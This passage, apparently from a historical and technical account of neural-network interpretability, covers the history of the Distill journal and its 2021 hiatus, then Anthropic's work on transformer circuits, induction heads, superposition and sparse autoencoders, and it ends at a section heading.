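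In the 2018 update, the editors reported more than a million unique readers and 2.9 million views across the journal's 12 papers, or roughly 240,000 views per paper. The papers averaged 23 citations each on Google Scholar. That would have put Distill in the top 2% of journals in a standard index, but the editors called the comparison somewhat unfair, because a journal that publishes so little can more easily publish mostly influential papers. With only 12 papers, one or two popular ones can also raise the average a great deal. The figures show that Distill found a large audience, but they don't measure how much its readers understood.

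Two months earlier, Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, had asked in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018) whether Distill was really a Google publication. Counting people once for each article they wrote, he found 26 authors across its ten pieces, 21 of them Google employees. Three editors, Olah, Carter and Arvind Satyanarayan, accounted for 12 of the 26, though Satyanarayan had become an editor only after his paper came out. Carter and Olah had called Distill an independent organization, but Anderson found no record of one, and Google owned the web domain. He emailed the editors and got no answer.

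Stephen Downes replied on his blog that The Scholarly Kitchen was largely an advocacy site for publishers and that people already took Distill seriously. His reply does not address Anderson's point about independence, though it may be true and fits the readership figures. The editors responded to that problem in August 2018, when they admitted that conflicts of interest were common in such a small community and introduced a procedure for appointing an outside "acting editor", whose name would appear in the review record.

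The journal and Olah's research group continued to overlap. Goh was an author in 2017 and a commenter in 2019, Schubert helped organize the discussion article, and Nick Cammarata helped draft the essay that closed the journal.

### Editing as apprenticeship

Distill's editors knew from the start that most researchers lacked the design skills its articles required, so they taught authors while editing their work, helping with diagrams, writing style and the order of ideas. In 2018 they estimated that this took 20 to 80 hours per article, and they later recalled spending more than 50 hours on some early submissions. Authors could easily spend over 100 hours on an article themselves. The editors were unpaid volunteers with full-time research jobs, so one demanding article could take up their spare time for weeks.

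Mentoring authors produced some articles the editors were proud of, but it also made reviews slow and indecisive. An editor who had spent weeks improving an article then had to decide whether to reject it. In August 2018 the journal stopped promising mentorship and began to judge only complete articles, as submitted. It had also fallen behind on its prize. It had received 59 entries, some of them lecture series many hours long, and had not named a winner.

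People could also learn through the journal's public Slack, where anyone could join the circuits channel and newcomers who asked might get a small project. Olah counted about 300 members in 2020, of whom about one in 15 took part regularly and one in 30 did research. He also mentioned several unpublished drafts. The thread eventually had nine authors, seven of whom had also written other papers with members of Olah's group, so little of the outside activity was published.

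One advantage of a chat channel over an editor's inbox for teaching is that people can ask for help before their project has taken shape. But the channel did not entirely remove the editors' conflict between helping people and rejecting their work, because the experienced members who gave advice could also decide which articles joined the thread.

### The hiatus of July 2021

On July 2, 2021, the editors announced a one-year break that might become permanent, and it did. Olah, Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted the announcement, *Distill Hiatus* (Distill, 2021). It begins with the founding theory that a journal would persuade universities and other institutions to credit interactive articles, which the editors no longer believed. They had found that open-minded institutions valued a good article wherever it appeared, and that publication in Distill did not persuade conservative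 ones.

They had also misjudged why such articles were rare. Writing one took a great deal of time and a combination of scientific and design skills that few people have, and this held authors back more than the lack of a venue. The editors gave no figures for either conclusion, so both rest on their impressions from working with authors. The second is easier to accept because their own editing hours support it. Checking the first would require knowing how hiring and promotion committees treated Distill papers.

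In *Distill Hiatus*, the editors credited the journal's benefits to mentorship, encouragement, good articles by people involved in it, and a free web template that many outside authors used. They thought that being a journal often got in the way of these things. Editors' help came too late, because a submitted article already had its basic structure. The help also went to whoever submitted, whether or not an editor was the right mentor for them. An editor who contributed enough to deserve co-authorship could no longer judge the article independently.

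The editors also responded to criticism that they published their own articles. They said that few people wanted to write such articles, that the editors were naturally among those few, and that many satisfied readers probably stayed silent. They said they had held back several editors' articles to avoid looking corrupt, though they thought readers would have valued them.

This defends the articles better than it defends the journal. The critics doubted whether editors would judge their colleagues as strictly as strangers, and an article's popularity is not evidence that they would. Using outside acting editors was a better answer, though in a small field they too may be friends or collaborators. The editors partly conceded the point when they concluded that a structure that makes useful work look corrupt is probably a bad one.

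Several volunteers burned out. The editors blamed standards they could not meet and conflicting goals, such as writing beautiful articles while also running an independent venue. By 2021 Distill's reviews had become about as slow as an ordinary journal's, which left authors little reason to wait for its decisions.

### Self-publication or peer review

The editors now recommended that most authors self-publish. They pointed to physics, where researchers in many areas mainly publish on arXiv. arXiv could not host interactive articles, but David Ha and his collaborators had shown that a separate website for a single article worked well. Such a site does not belong to any one author's employer, so it also solves the credit problem that had driven Olah from his blog. His group at Anthropic later published on its own website.

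Self-publication is fast, lets authors choose any format, and does not require an article to fit a journal's scope. The editors also thought it improved incentives, because authors who ask colleagues for comments have a strong reason to organize the process quickly, and the colleagues concentrate on helping instead of on reaching a verdict. Commenters on *Publish or perish*, a post on the forum LessWrong, make a similar case for forums, where researchers discuss a post openly within days, while journal reviewers write in private.

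The editors conceded that peer review can catch errors and false results, spare readers bad papers, give junior researchers feedback, and make rival groups answer each other's criticism, and that anonymous review may be fairer. But they doubted that journals achieved these things well enough to justify the effort, since most papers have only a handful of readers, often the same people who would have to review them. They suggested concentrating review on important or disputed papers, as the discussion article had done.

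Later complaints about machine-learning conferences support part of this argument. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a “Refutations and Critiques” Track* (2025) argues that reviewers regularly accept misleading or flawed studies and that the conferences have no robust way to correct them. Raffel's *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* describes venues struggling with so many submissions that one journal now limits how many papers an author may submit each year. If reviewers can't keep up, many reviews will be shallow. But the 2025 paper's proposed track for criticism is still a form of organized review, and readers need some kind of filter more when there are more papers.

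Informal review depends on knowing people who will read a draft, a weakness the editors hardly discussed. Someone at a large laboratory can ask ten experts, but a student elsewhere may not know any, and Distill's mentorship had been most useful to people in that position. Publication doesn't guarantee comments either. Oderinwale (2025) notes in *Distilling Research at Scale* that most papers on alphaXiv, a site built for public comments on preprints, have none. The LessWrong commenters were describing a forum with an established community, which most personal websites lack.

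Lockwood (2021), in *In Defense of the Paper*, raised a related objection three months before the hiatus. He argued that Distill-style articles require web design and visualization skills unrelated to research, while a plain paper requires only the ability to write. Large companies and well-funded laboratories would therefore produce most of these articles and attract most of the attention. In his view, papers are hard to read because universities and conferences reward researchers for publishing many papers and setting records on benchmarks, and a new format would not change that.

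Lockwood has a point about who has the means to do the work, and the hours the editors spent confirm it. But he mainly considers the author's effort, while *Research Debt* is about the reader's. A paper that takes one person little effort to write can take hundreds of people hours to understand, including students with few colleagues to ask. Lockwood and the editors agreed that changing the format would not change what institutions reward.

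The strongest argument for outside review of circuits research is that its evidence is easy to misjudge. The image that most strongly activates a neuron can look convincing and still mislead, and the people best able to judge such evidence usually belonged to the small group that produced it. Self-published work can still be checked independently, but only if people choose to spend weeks on someone else's results. The discussion article got that effort because two editors invited and organized it.

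The editors said they did not hand Distill to someone else because they wanted to preserve its unusual vision and suspected that the journal's existence was discouraging others from trying something similar. Oderinwale found in 2025 that no successor had appeared. She attributes this mainly to the work involved, since each article needed a subject specialist, a web developer and a visualization expert, and the team never made its methods easy enough for others to copy.

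## Reverse engineering small transformers at Anthropic, 2021–2022

The Clarity team had interpreted neurons and then the weights between them. When Olah and his colleagues at Anthropic began studying language models in 2021, they found that this method did not suit much of a transformer.

Attention heads, which InceptionV1 lacks, were one obstacle. The weight from an early curve detector to a later one is the same for every photograph, but how much one word affects another depends on the text, because a head computes new attention weights for every input. The residual stream was another obstacle, because there is no reason for its individual dimensions to mean anything and because it is crowded. Elhage and colleagues point out that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers together have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, as do the later layers, and everything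 that passes between the two groups has to fit through the stream.

The team found it much harder to form hypotheses about MLP neurons, which had seemed more promising because they resemble the neurons of an image network. The exceptions were neurons about 5% of the way through a model, which often fire for groups of short phrases with similar meanings.

So the team left out the MLP layers and trained toy transformers with at most two attention layers, while OpenAI's GPT-3 had 96 of each kind. Most of the toy models had 12 heads per layer and a residual stream of 768 numbers. Leaving out the MLP layers made the mathematics tractable, but a theory of attention alone can account for less than a third of a standard transformer, because MLP layers hold two-thirds of its parameters and many of its attention heads interact with them.

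### One layer as a sum of paths

Let $t_i$ be the token at position $i$, written as a list of about 50,000 zeros with a single 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the embedding matrix $W_E$ gives the token's vector in the stream, and multiplying the stream by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives the logits. A transformer with no layers does nothing else:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i.$$

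A zero-layer transformer's prediction depends only on the current token, so the best it can do is approximate bigram statistics, which record how often one token follows another. After "Barack", it should favor "Obama". The product $W_U W_E$ is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. It also appears in every larger transformer as the direct path from the embedding to the output, where it mostly supplies bigram statistics that the rest of the model does not capture.

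Now add one attention layer. Let $A^h_{ij}$ be the share of attention that head $h$ gives to position $j$ when it works at position $i$. Let $W_{OV}^h$ combine the matrix that produces the head's value vectors with the output matrix that transforms their sum. The unembedding multiplies the whole stream, and because multiplication distributes over addition, the logits separate into terms:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_j.$$

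Each term follows one route from an input token to the output, and the terms add up to the model's prediction. The Clarity team had also multiplied matrices to connect neurons in InceptionV1, but had to ignore a ReLU in between. Here, no such function lies between the token and the logits. The paper's only simplification is to leave out layer normalization, which rescales the stream each time a layer uses it.

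The shares $A^h_{ij}$ come from scores, which measure how well a query matches a key. With $W_{QK}^h$ for the head's query and key matrices combined, the score is

$$s^h_{ij} = t_i^T\; W_E^T W_{QK}^h W_E\; t_j,$$

and the softmax formula turns the scores into shares.

A one-layer head therefore amounts to two tables. The QK (query-key) circuit, $W_E^T W_{QK}^h W_E$, lists how strongly each possible current token attends to each possible earlier token. The OV (output-value) circuit, $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$, lists how much an earlier token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token once the head attends to it. Researchers can study the two separately. If they save the attention shares from one run of the model and hold them fixed in a second run, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, and only the OV circuits and the bigram table matter.

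Together the two tables describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, which are patterns of an earlier token, the current token and the next token, where any amount of text can separate the first two. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", a head can make "mind" more likely to come next. Most heads in these models use much of their capacity for copying, which makes a token more likely to appear again where it plausibly fits. Some heads can copy a word even when the tokenizer splits it the second time. A name like "Ralph" is often one token after a space but two, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. When the current token is "R", such a head attends to an earlier " Ralph" and makes "alph" more likely.

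The tables also predict errors. The QK circuit relates the earlier token to the current one, and the OV circuit relates the earlier token to the next one, but neither relates all three. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and in either case it raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". It therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues frequently saw such errors, though they had not measured how much the errors reduced the model's performance. As with the baseball that made a network mistake a whale for a shark, someone could foresee these odd mistakes from the network's internals, and here they follow directly from the algebra.

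In 2020 Olah had challenged the field to understand one network completely. A one-layer attention-only model comes close, but Elhage and colleagues qualified what "understand" meant. With 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, and 12 heads have 24 tables. The heads themselves contain only about 2.4 million weights, so the tables are a greatly expanded view of them. Each step of the calculation is clear, but nobody can keep all of it in mind, so the paper compares this kind of understanding to that of a giant linear regression or a large database.

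The team used eigenvalues to summarize a table. A vector is an eigenvector of a matrix if multiplying by the matrix only stretches or flips it, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. In an OV circuit, a positive eigenvalue means roughly that some group of tokens raises the logits of that same group, which is what copying requires. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads copied to a significant degree. The team did not regard the test as proof. A matrix can have positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it receives.

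### An induction head, step by step

A second attention layer allows a new kind of computation because its heads take their input from a stream that already contains the first layer's output. An earlier head's output can enter a later head's query, key or value, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. In the two-layer model they analyzed, K-composition was the important case and produced induction heads.

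If the pattern in "fig owl tin fig" repeats, the next token is "owl". To predict this, a head at the final "fig" should attend to "owl", since "owl" came after the earlier "fig".

A one-layer head cannot reliably attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. Its score for attending from "fig" to "owl" is one fixed entry in the QK table, regardless of which token comes before "owl". In the text "fig tin owl fig", the last "fig" should attend to "tin", but the scores for "owl" and "tin" are the same as in a text where "owl" follows "fig". The head's scores may also vary with distance, but they cannot depend on which token followed "fig".

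In a two-layer model, a head in the first layer attends from each position to the previous one and copies that token's identity into the stream, in dimensions that do not interfere with the token already there. The stream then contains "owl, preceded by fig" at "owl", "tin, preceded by owl" at "tin", and "fig, preceded by tin" at the final "fig".

The induction head in the second layer forms its query from the current token, "fig", and its keys from the copied information about preceding tokens. The key at "owl" matches the query. Suppose this match scores 5 and the other three positions score 0. Softmax then gives "owl" a share of the attention equal to $e^5/(e^5+3)$, or about 98%. The head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to, so it raises the logit of "owl".

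In the algebra, the decisive part of the score is

$$t_i^T\; W_E^T\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E\; t_{j-1},$$

where "ind" stands for the induction head and "prev" for the previous-token head. It compares the current token with the token at $j-1$, one place before the position that receives the attention. The table in the middle has to contain large positive numbers where the two tokens are the same.

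The table does not record which tokens tend to follow which, so the mechanism should work on text unlike anything in the training data. The team tested this on random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. It also checked the weights and found that every induction head had strongly positive eigenvalues in both its OV circuit and the matching table above. The team had picked out these heads for their large K-composition, but that did not guarantee positive eigenvalues. A large interaction can also be negative, and a head that interacted strongly with the previous-token head would not necessarily copy.

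The researchers also measured the effect of V-composition, in which one head moves information that another has already moved. They ran the model repeatedly with its attention patterns fixed, replacing each head's output with the value saved from the previous run to remove longer chains of heads. These chains made little difference in this model.

Olah later published a correction because a bug in the team's software had distorted the diagram of which heads interact. The corrected diagram still linked the induction heads to the previous-token head, but it showed that two induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The model was more complex than the paper had presented it, although the paper had already described more elaborate induction heads of this sort in other models.

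Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, reported an independent test in a comment on the follow-up paper. His group found similar pairs of heads in its own two-layer models and replaced their attention scores with idealized ones. Perfect previous-token attention recovered 99% of the performance that the model lost without the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple rule that attends to exact matches or to the start of the text recovered about 65%, and a rule for matches of two tokens in a row added 10 percentage points. The basic account of the mechanism is right, but it leaves about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained.

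### The abrupt change in training

In March 2022, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues) proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning usually means that a model picks up a task, such as translation, from a few examples in its prompt. The paper defines it more broadly, as predicting later tokens better than earlier ones.

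To measure this, the researchers compared a model's loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. They studied 34 transformers throughout training. These included small models with one to six layers, with and without MLP layers, and six full-scale Anthropic models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

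Because the weights of large models were too hard to analyze, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines induction heads by their behavior. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token earlier in the sequence, and raises that token's logit.

Every model with more than one layer abruptly got better at in-context learning early in training. Before the change, loss was less than 0.15 nats lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. Afterward the difference was about 0.4 nats, so the model gave the correct token roughly 1.5 times the probability at the later position. Induction heads formed during the same period. The change also appeared as a bump in the overall loss curve, which Olah had first noticed in a two-layer model. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, had no bump and gained little in-context learning.

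The model's predictions on particular words fit the explanation. In the opening of the first *Harry Potter* novel, the model became much better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", a mistake an induction head would cause because both earlier instances of "Mrs" had come before "Dursley".

The paper places the window at about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, but at about 1 to 3 billion in its description of the small models. The researchers said that no scheduled adjustment to the training settings explained the change. But the small models' learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the lower range. The researchers also trained each model only once and, within a dataset, on the same text in the same order. A second set of small models, trained only on books, went through the same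 change, so a peculiarity of the data is an unlikely cause.

### Changing the architecture and removing heads

Two things can happen at the same time without one causing the other, so the researchers also altered the models. In the "smeared key" models, each head could mix the key of the previous token into the current one:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns in training. This does the previous-token head's job without another layer. If induction heads are what produces the improvement, a one-layer model with smeared keys should now improve too, and it did. Two-layer models changed earlier than before. The experiment shows that the ability to match on the preceding token is enough to set off the change, though larger models might use other mechanisms as well.

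The most direct test was to remove heads one at a time from a trained model and measure in-context learning again. The researchers did this more than 50,000 times across the small models and their training snapshots. In the attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing most other heads increased measured in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest this is because some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge or context, so damaging the model's general knowledge leaves more tokens for which context helps.

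In attention-only models the heads' contributions are nearly additive, so removing one head gives a fair measure of its importance. A head's importance is harder to judge in models with MLP layers, because removing it may disrupt neurons that depend on its output for unrelated reasons, or another head may compensate for its absence. The researchers considered the result only suggestive for these models.

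### Why the case for large models is weaker

The researchers rated their own evidence. The ratings below give the strongest argument Olsson and colleagues had for each claim.

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

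The paper includes no removal experiments on the large models. The compute required grows faster than the model, because a bigger model has more heads and each test takes longer. By the paper's formula, testing every head of the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 10,000 times as much compute as testing every head of the 13-million-parameter one. The large models also had only about 15 saved snapshots each, compared with 200 for the small ones, so changes that happened at different times can easily seem simultaneous.

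Another possibility is that a model first learns to combine heads across layers during this window. Induction heads would then form alongside other, undiscovered combinations, and a large model has many more heads available for those. Olsson and colleagues called this the most compelling alternative. Their evidence against it was that the curves were similar at every model size, along with some examples from their largest model.

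In that 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that passed the random-token test and also did something more abstract. When the same sentence appeared in English, French and German, one head attended to the matching word, roughly following the order of the translation. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1", where the number shows whether the line pairs a month or a color with an animal or a fruit. It placed about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the correct combination, compared with about 25% if it had attended equally to all earlier lines. Such heads seem to complete patterns by matching similar things instead of identical tokens. But they are hand-picked examples, and the translation head fits the definition of an induction head only loosely, since it scored 0.20 on the paper's copying measure, against 0.89 for a head that copied literally.

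The score raises another doubt, because after the change it was about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model. The larger models made better predictions throughout the text, but gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. The researchers found the equal scores strange and offered only a partial explanation, that the same gain is harder to achieve from a lower starting loss. Yet large models are far better than tiny ones at learning tasks from a few examples, which is why in-context learning became famous with GPT-3. A measure that rates them equally seems to miss much of that ability. The paper therefore makes a convincing case that induction heads cause the abrupt change, but a much weaker one that they explain what people usually mean by in-context learning in large models, so the "Medium" rating in the bottom right of the table seems too high.

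The paper gave better support to universality, for which the Clarity team had only anecdotal evidence. Induction heads appeared in all the models with more than one layer, which they need in order to form, and in Redwood's models. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, used the paper's test and found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, public models from other developers. However, different circuits can produce the same behavior. Unlike Anthropic's models, GPT-2 adds information about position to the stream, and the researchers saw signs of another mechanism there, in which an earlier head finds the previous "fig" and copies its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends to it.

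### Rereading the framework in terms of features

The framework describes heads by tables of tokens, which works better for heads that copy literally than for a head that matches French words to German ones. In July 2025, Olah returned to this problem in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a collection of short research notes. He explained that his group had no way to extract features in superposition when it wrote the framework, so it used eigenvalues to describe many things that are more natural to describe in terms of features.

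In the new description, a copying head turns a feature X, such as the presence of a certain word, into a feature that makes the model produce X, which he writes as say(X). A previous-token head turns X into prev(X), meaning that X was present one token earlier. An induction head has the same OV circuit as a copying head. Its QK circuit pairs X at the current position with prev(X) at an earlier one. The QK circuit can also match further back, pairing prev(Y) at the current position with a feature at the earlier position that means Y was two tokens back.

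This also explains why the eigenvalue test could detect a feature-to-feature pattern without anyone first identifying the features. In a small model, the token embeddings serve as rough, simple features, and the unembeddings as the matching say(X) features. If a head turns each X into its own say(X), the table between them has large positive numbers on its diagonal, and its eigenvalues are positive.

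The same description could cover the translation head, because X need not be a single token and could be a meaning that several languages express. Olah's note does not test this or report any new experiment, and Anthropic asks readers to treat such notes like thoughts a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The note still concerns attention heads and leaves open what the MLP layers compute.

### Softmax Linear Units

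Instead of finding better ways to study MLP neurons, one can change the network so that its neurons are easier to understand. Anthropic tried this in *Softmax Linear Units*, published in June 2022. A softmax linear unit (SoLU) replaces the simple function that each MLP neuron applies to its total. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the totals of all the neurons in a layer at one position, neuron $i$ gets the activation

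$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_k e^{x_k}}.$$

The fraction comes from the same softmax formula that turns attention scores into shares, so raising one neuron's total lowers the fractions of the others in its layer. In a layer of three neurons, totals of (4, 1, 1) become activations of about (3.6, 0.05, 0.05), while totals of (2, 2, 2) become (0.67, 0.67, 0.67). One strongly active neuron keeps nearly all of its value and suppresses the others, but a signal spread evenly over all three shrinks to a third. With ReLU, both sets of totals would pass through unchanged. The softmax fraction therefore encourages the network to give a feature its own neuron rather than spread it over many neurons in superposition.

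According to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website where the group published its papers, exercises and videos, SoLU increased the fraction of neurons that appear to correspond to understandable concepts. In a February 2023 note, Olah reported that outside researchers had confirmed that typical neurons in ordinary language models are polysemantic. He was relieved that his group was not alone in finding them so hard to interpret.

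A larger share of understandable neurons does not show that the network as a whole became easier to understand. The function penalizes features that are spread over many neurons, but the network may still need to store them. If it represents them with small activations, or in the neurons that remain confusing, the number of readable neurons would rise while those features became harder to find. Judging whether that happens requires some idea of how many features a network stores and why it mixes them, which the group studied in its next paper.

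## Superposition, dictionary learning and attribution graphs, 2022–2025

The Clarity team had proposed superposition to explain why InceptionV1 spreads a car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. The team could not check this explanation properly because nobody knows the full set of features in a trained network. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training tiny networks to store features they had invented.

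### Two features in one dimension

Each input is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one per feature. A number is zero with probability $S$, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that stores feature $i$, and the network uses the same directions to recover the features. Training minimizes

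$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance that the researchers gave to feature $i$.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. With $W = [1, 0]$, the network stores one feature exactly and always outputs the other's average value. With $W = [1, -1]$, it stores both features in opposite directions. If the input is (0.8, 0), then $h$ is 0.8 and the values before ReLU are 0.8 and −0.8. ReLU changes the negative value to zero, so the network recovers the input perfectly. The network makes errors when both features are present. For example, the input (0.8, 0.5) gives $h = 0.3$ and an output of (0.3, 0), which is wrong by 0.5 in both places.

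How much this matters depends on how often the features occur together. If they are equally important and each is present with probability $p = 1 - S$, the average loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$ when the model stores one feature and $p^2/3$ when it stores both with the bias at zero.

| How often each feature is present | Loss, storing one | Loss, storing both |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
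| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Storing both features is better when each is present less than 4/7 of the time, and much better when they are rare. The ReLU is essential because without it, the input (0.8, 0) would produce −0.8 for the absent feature, and a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on this problem and varied the sparsity and relative importance of the features, the networks switched abruptly from one arrangement to another, much as the formulas predict.

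With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data keeps the two most important features at right angles and drops the rest. If the features are equally important and each is present 5% of the time, the five directions form a regular pentagon. A feature with value 1 adds about 0.31 to each of its two neighbors and −0.81 to each of the other two. ReLU removes the negative values, a slightly negative bias removes most of the positive ones, and the weights grow a little to compensate.

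For larger networks, the team measured what share of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^4}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

The sum runs over all the features, including feature $i$ itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, a feature in an opposite pair 1/2, and a feature in a pentagon 2/5. In a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at these values and at a few other fractions that correspond to triangles, tetrahedra and similar shapes. The researchers suspected that this geometry was at least partly an artifact of their setup, in which the features are independent and identical in every respect. Related features in real networks are probably neither independent nor identical.

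The toy models prove that training can produce superposition, provided that features are rare. They do not show that language models use it. The team also trained small networks to calculate absolute values while their features were in superposition, and hypothesized that real networks noisily simulate much larger, sparser ones. Testing this hypothesis would require a way to find a network's features when researchers had not chosen them in advance.

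### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

One way to avoid the search is to train networks that have no superposition, which was the hope behind softmax linear units. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report that those units may have made some neurons easier to interpret but others harder. The team then trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

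A small calculation shows why. Suppose one of four equally likely features, A to D, is always present, and each predicts a different next token. The network has a single neuron, which either fires or doesn't. If it fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the network always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favors the neuron that fires for two features.

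The result also weakens the 2020 argument that polysemantic neurons seem to come from superposition, since a neuron can have several meanings without it. Anthropic stopped trying to make models interpretable by forcing their activations to be sparse. OpenAI later trained models with sparse weights.

### Sparse autoencoders

Anthropic's alternative was to leave the language model alone and extract its features afterward with a second network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Let $x$ now be the list of activations in one layer of the language model. The SAE computes an activation $f_i$ for each of its features and rebuilds $x$ from them:

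$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

The vector $e_i$ detects the feature, and $d_i$, which has length 1, is the feature's direction in the layer. There are usually many more features than neurons. The SAE learns all the vectors and biases by minimizing

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalizes errors in the copy, while the second, called the L1 penalty, penalizes the total activation of the features.

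Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 4), and the SAE has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can write the activations as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), for a penalty of $7\lambda$, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), for a penalty of $5\lambda$. Both are exact, so training favors the version with one active feature. Learning directions that can reconstruct data with few active features is called dictionary learning, and the set of learned directions is called a dictionary.

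The penalty also introduces an error. If only (0.6, 0.8) is active, the loss is $(5-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 5 - \lambda/2$. The SAE therefore slightly understates the feature's strength, and a larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser but less accurate copy.

Bricken and colleagues chose sparse autoencoders (SAEs) over stronger dictionary-learning methods, which search more thoroughly for the best combination of directions. They did so partly because SAEs could handle billions of examples, and partly because a stronger method might recover features that the language model itself cannot use. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so it should have roughly the same ability to separate features.

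The researchers credit Lee Sharkey and his co-authors with focusing on SAEs before Anthropic did. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues developed the approach in parallel in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024). Their SAE features for a six-layer model were also much easier to interpret than the model's neurons.

### A one-layer model with 512 neurons

The language model in Anthropic's 2023 paper had one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. The MLP layer mattered most because Anthropic's 2021 theory of small transformers had left such layers out. The team trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the layer's activations, and mostly studied one with 4,096 features.

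One of the 4,096 features responds to Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 98% when the feature is strongly active and 25% when it is barely active. No single neuron matches the feature. The neuron whose activations correlate best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and the feature's direction has appreciable weight on at least 27 neurons. Deleting the feature made the model's predictions of Arabic text worse, and fixing it at its highest observed value made the model write text that matched the researchers' interpretation.

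They had picked this feature because Arabic script is easy to identify by computer. To judge typical features, one of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. He saw examples from the whole range of activation, as Nick Cammarata had when he sorted image patches for the curve detectors, but this time the rater couldn't favor the team's hypothesis. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not even guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The sample was small, at 162 features and neurons in all. In a larger test, Anthropic's language model Claude used a written description of each feature or neuron to predict which tokens it makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

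Interpretable features might only reflect regularities in the text. To test this, the team trained an SAE on the language model with its weights shuffled. A similar control had shown that some saliency maps barely depended on a model's weights. Many of the SAE's features responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. The trained model must therefore add structure that the text alone does not supply.

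They also trained a second language model from a different random start. The typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for the typical neuron. This supports only the weakest form of universality, since both models had the same design and training data.

Anthropic invited outsiders to comment, as Distill had done with its discussion article. Neel Nanda trained an SAE on another one-layer model and confirmed that a significant fraction of its features were interpretable. But more than half of the features fired very rarely and had nearly the same detection vector, and he could not work out what that vector represented.

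To measure how much of the MLP layer the features captured, the team replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them. This did 21% as much damage to the model's predictions as deleting the layer, so the team says the features recover 79% of what the layer contributes. A dictionary of 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. The researchers urged caution about these percentages because the remainder may consist of very many rare features. The percentages also count features whether or not anyone can interpret them.

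### Features that split

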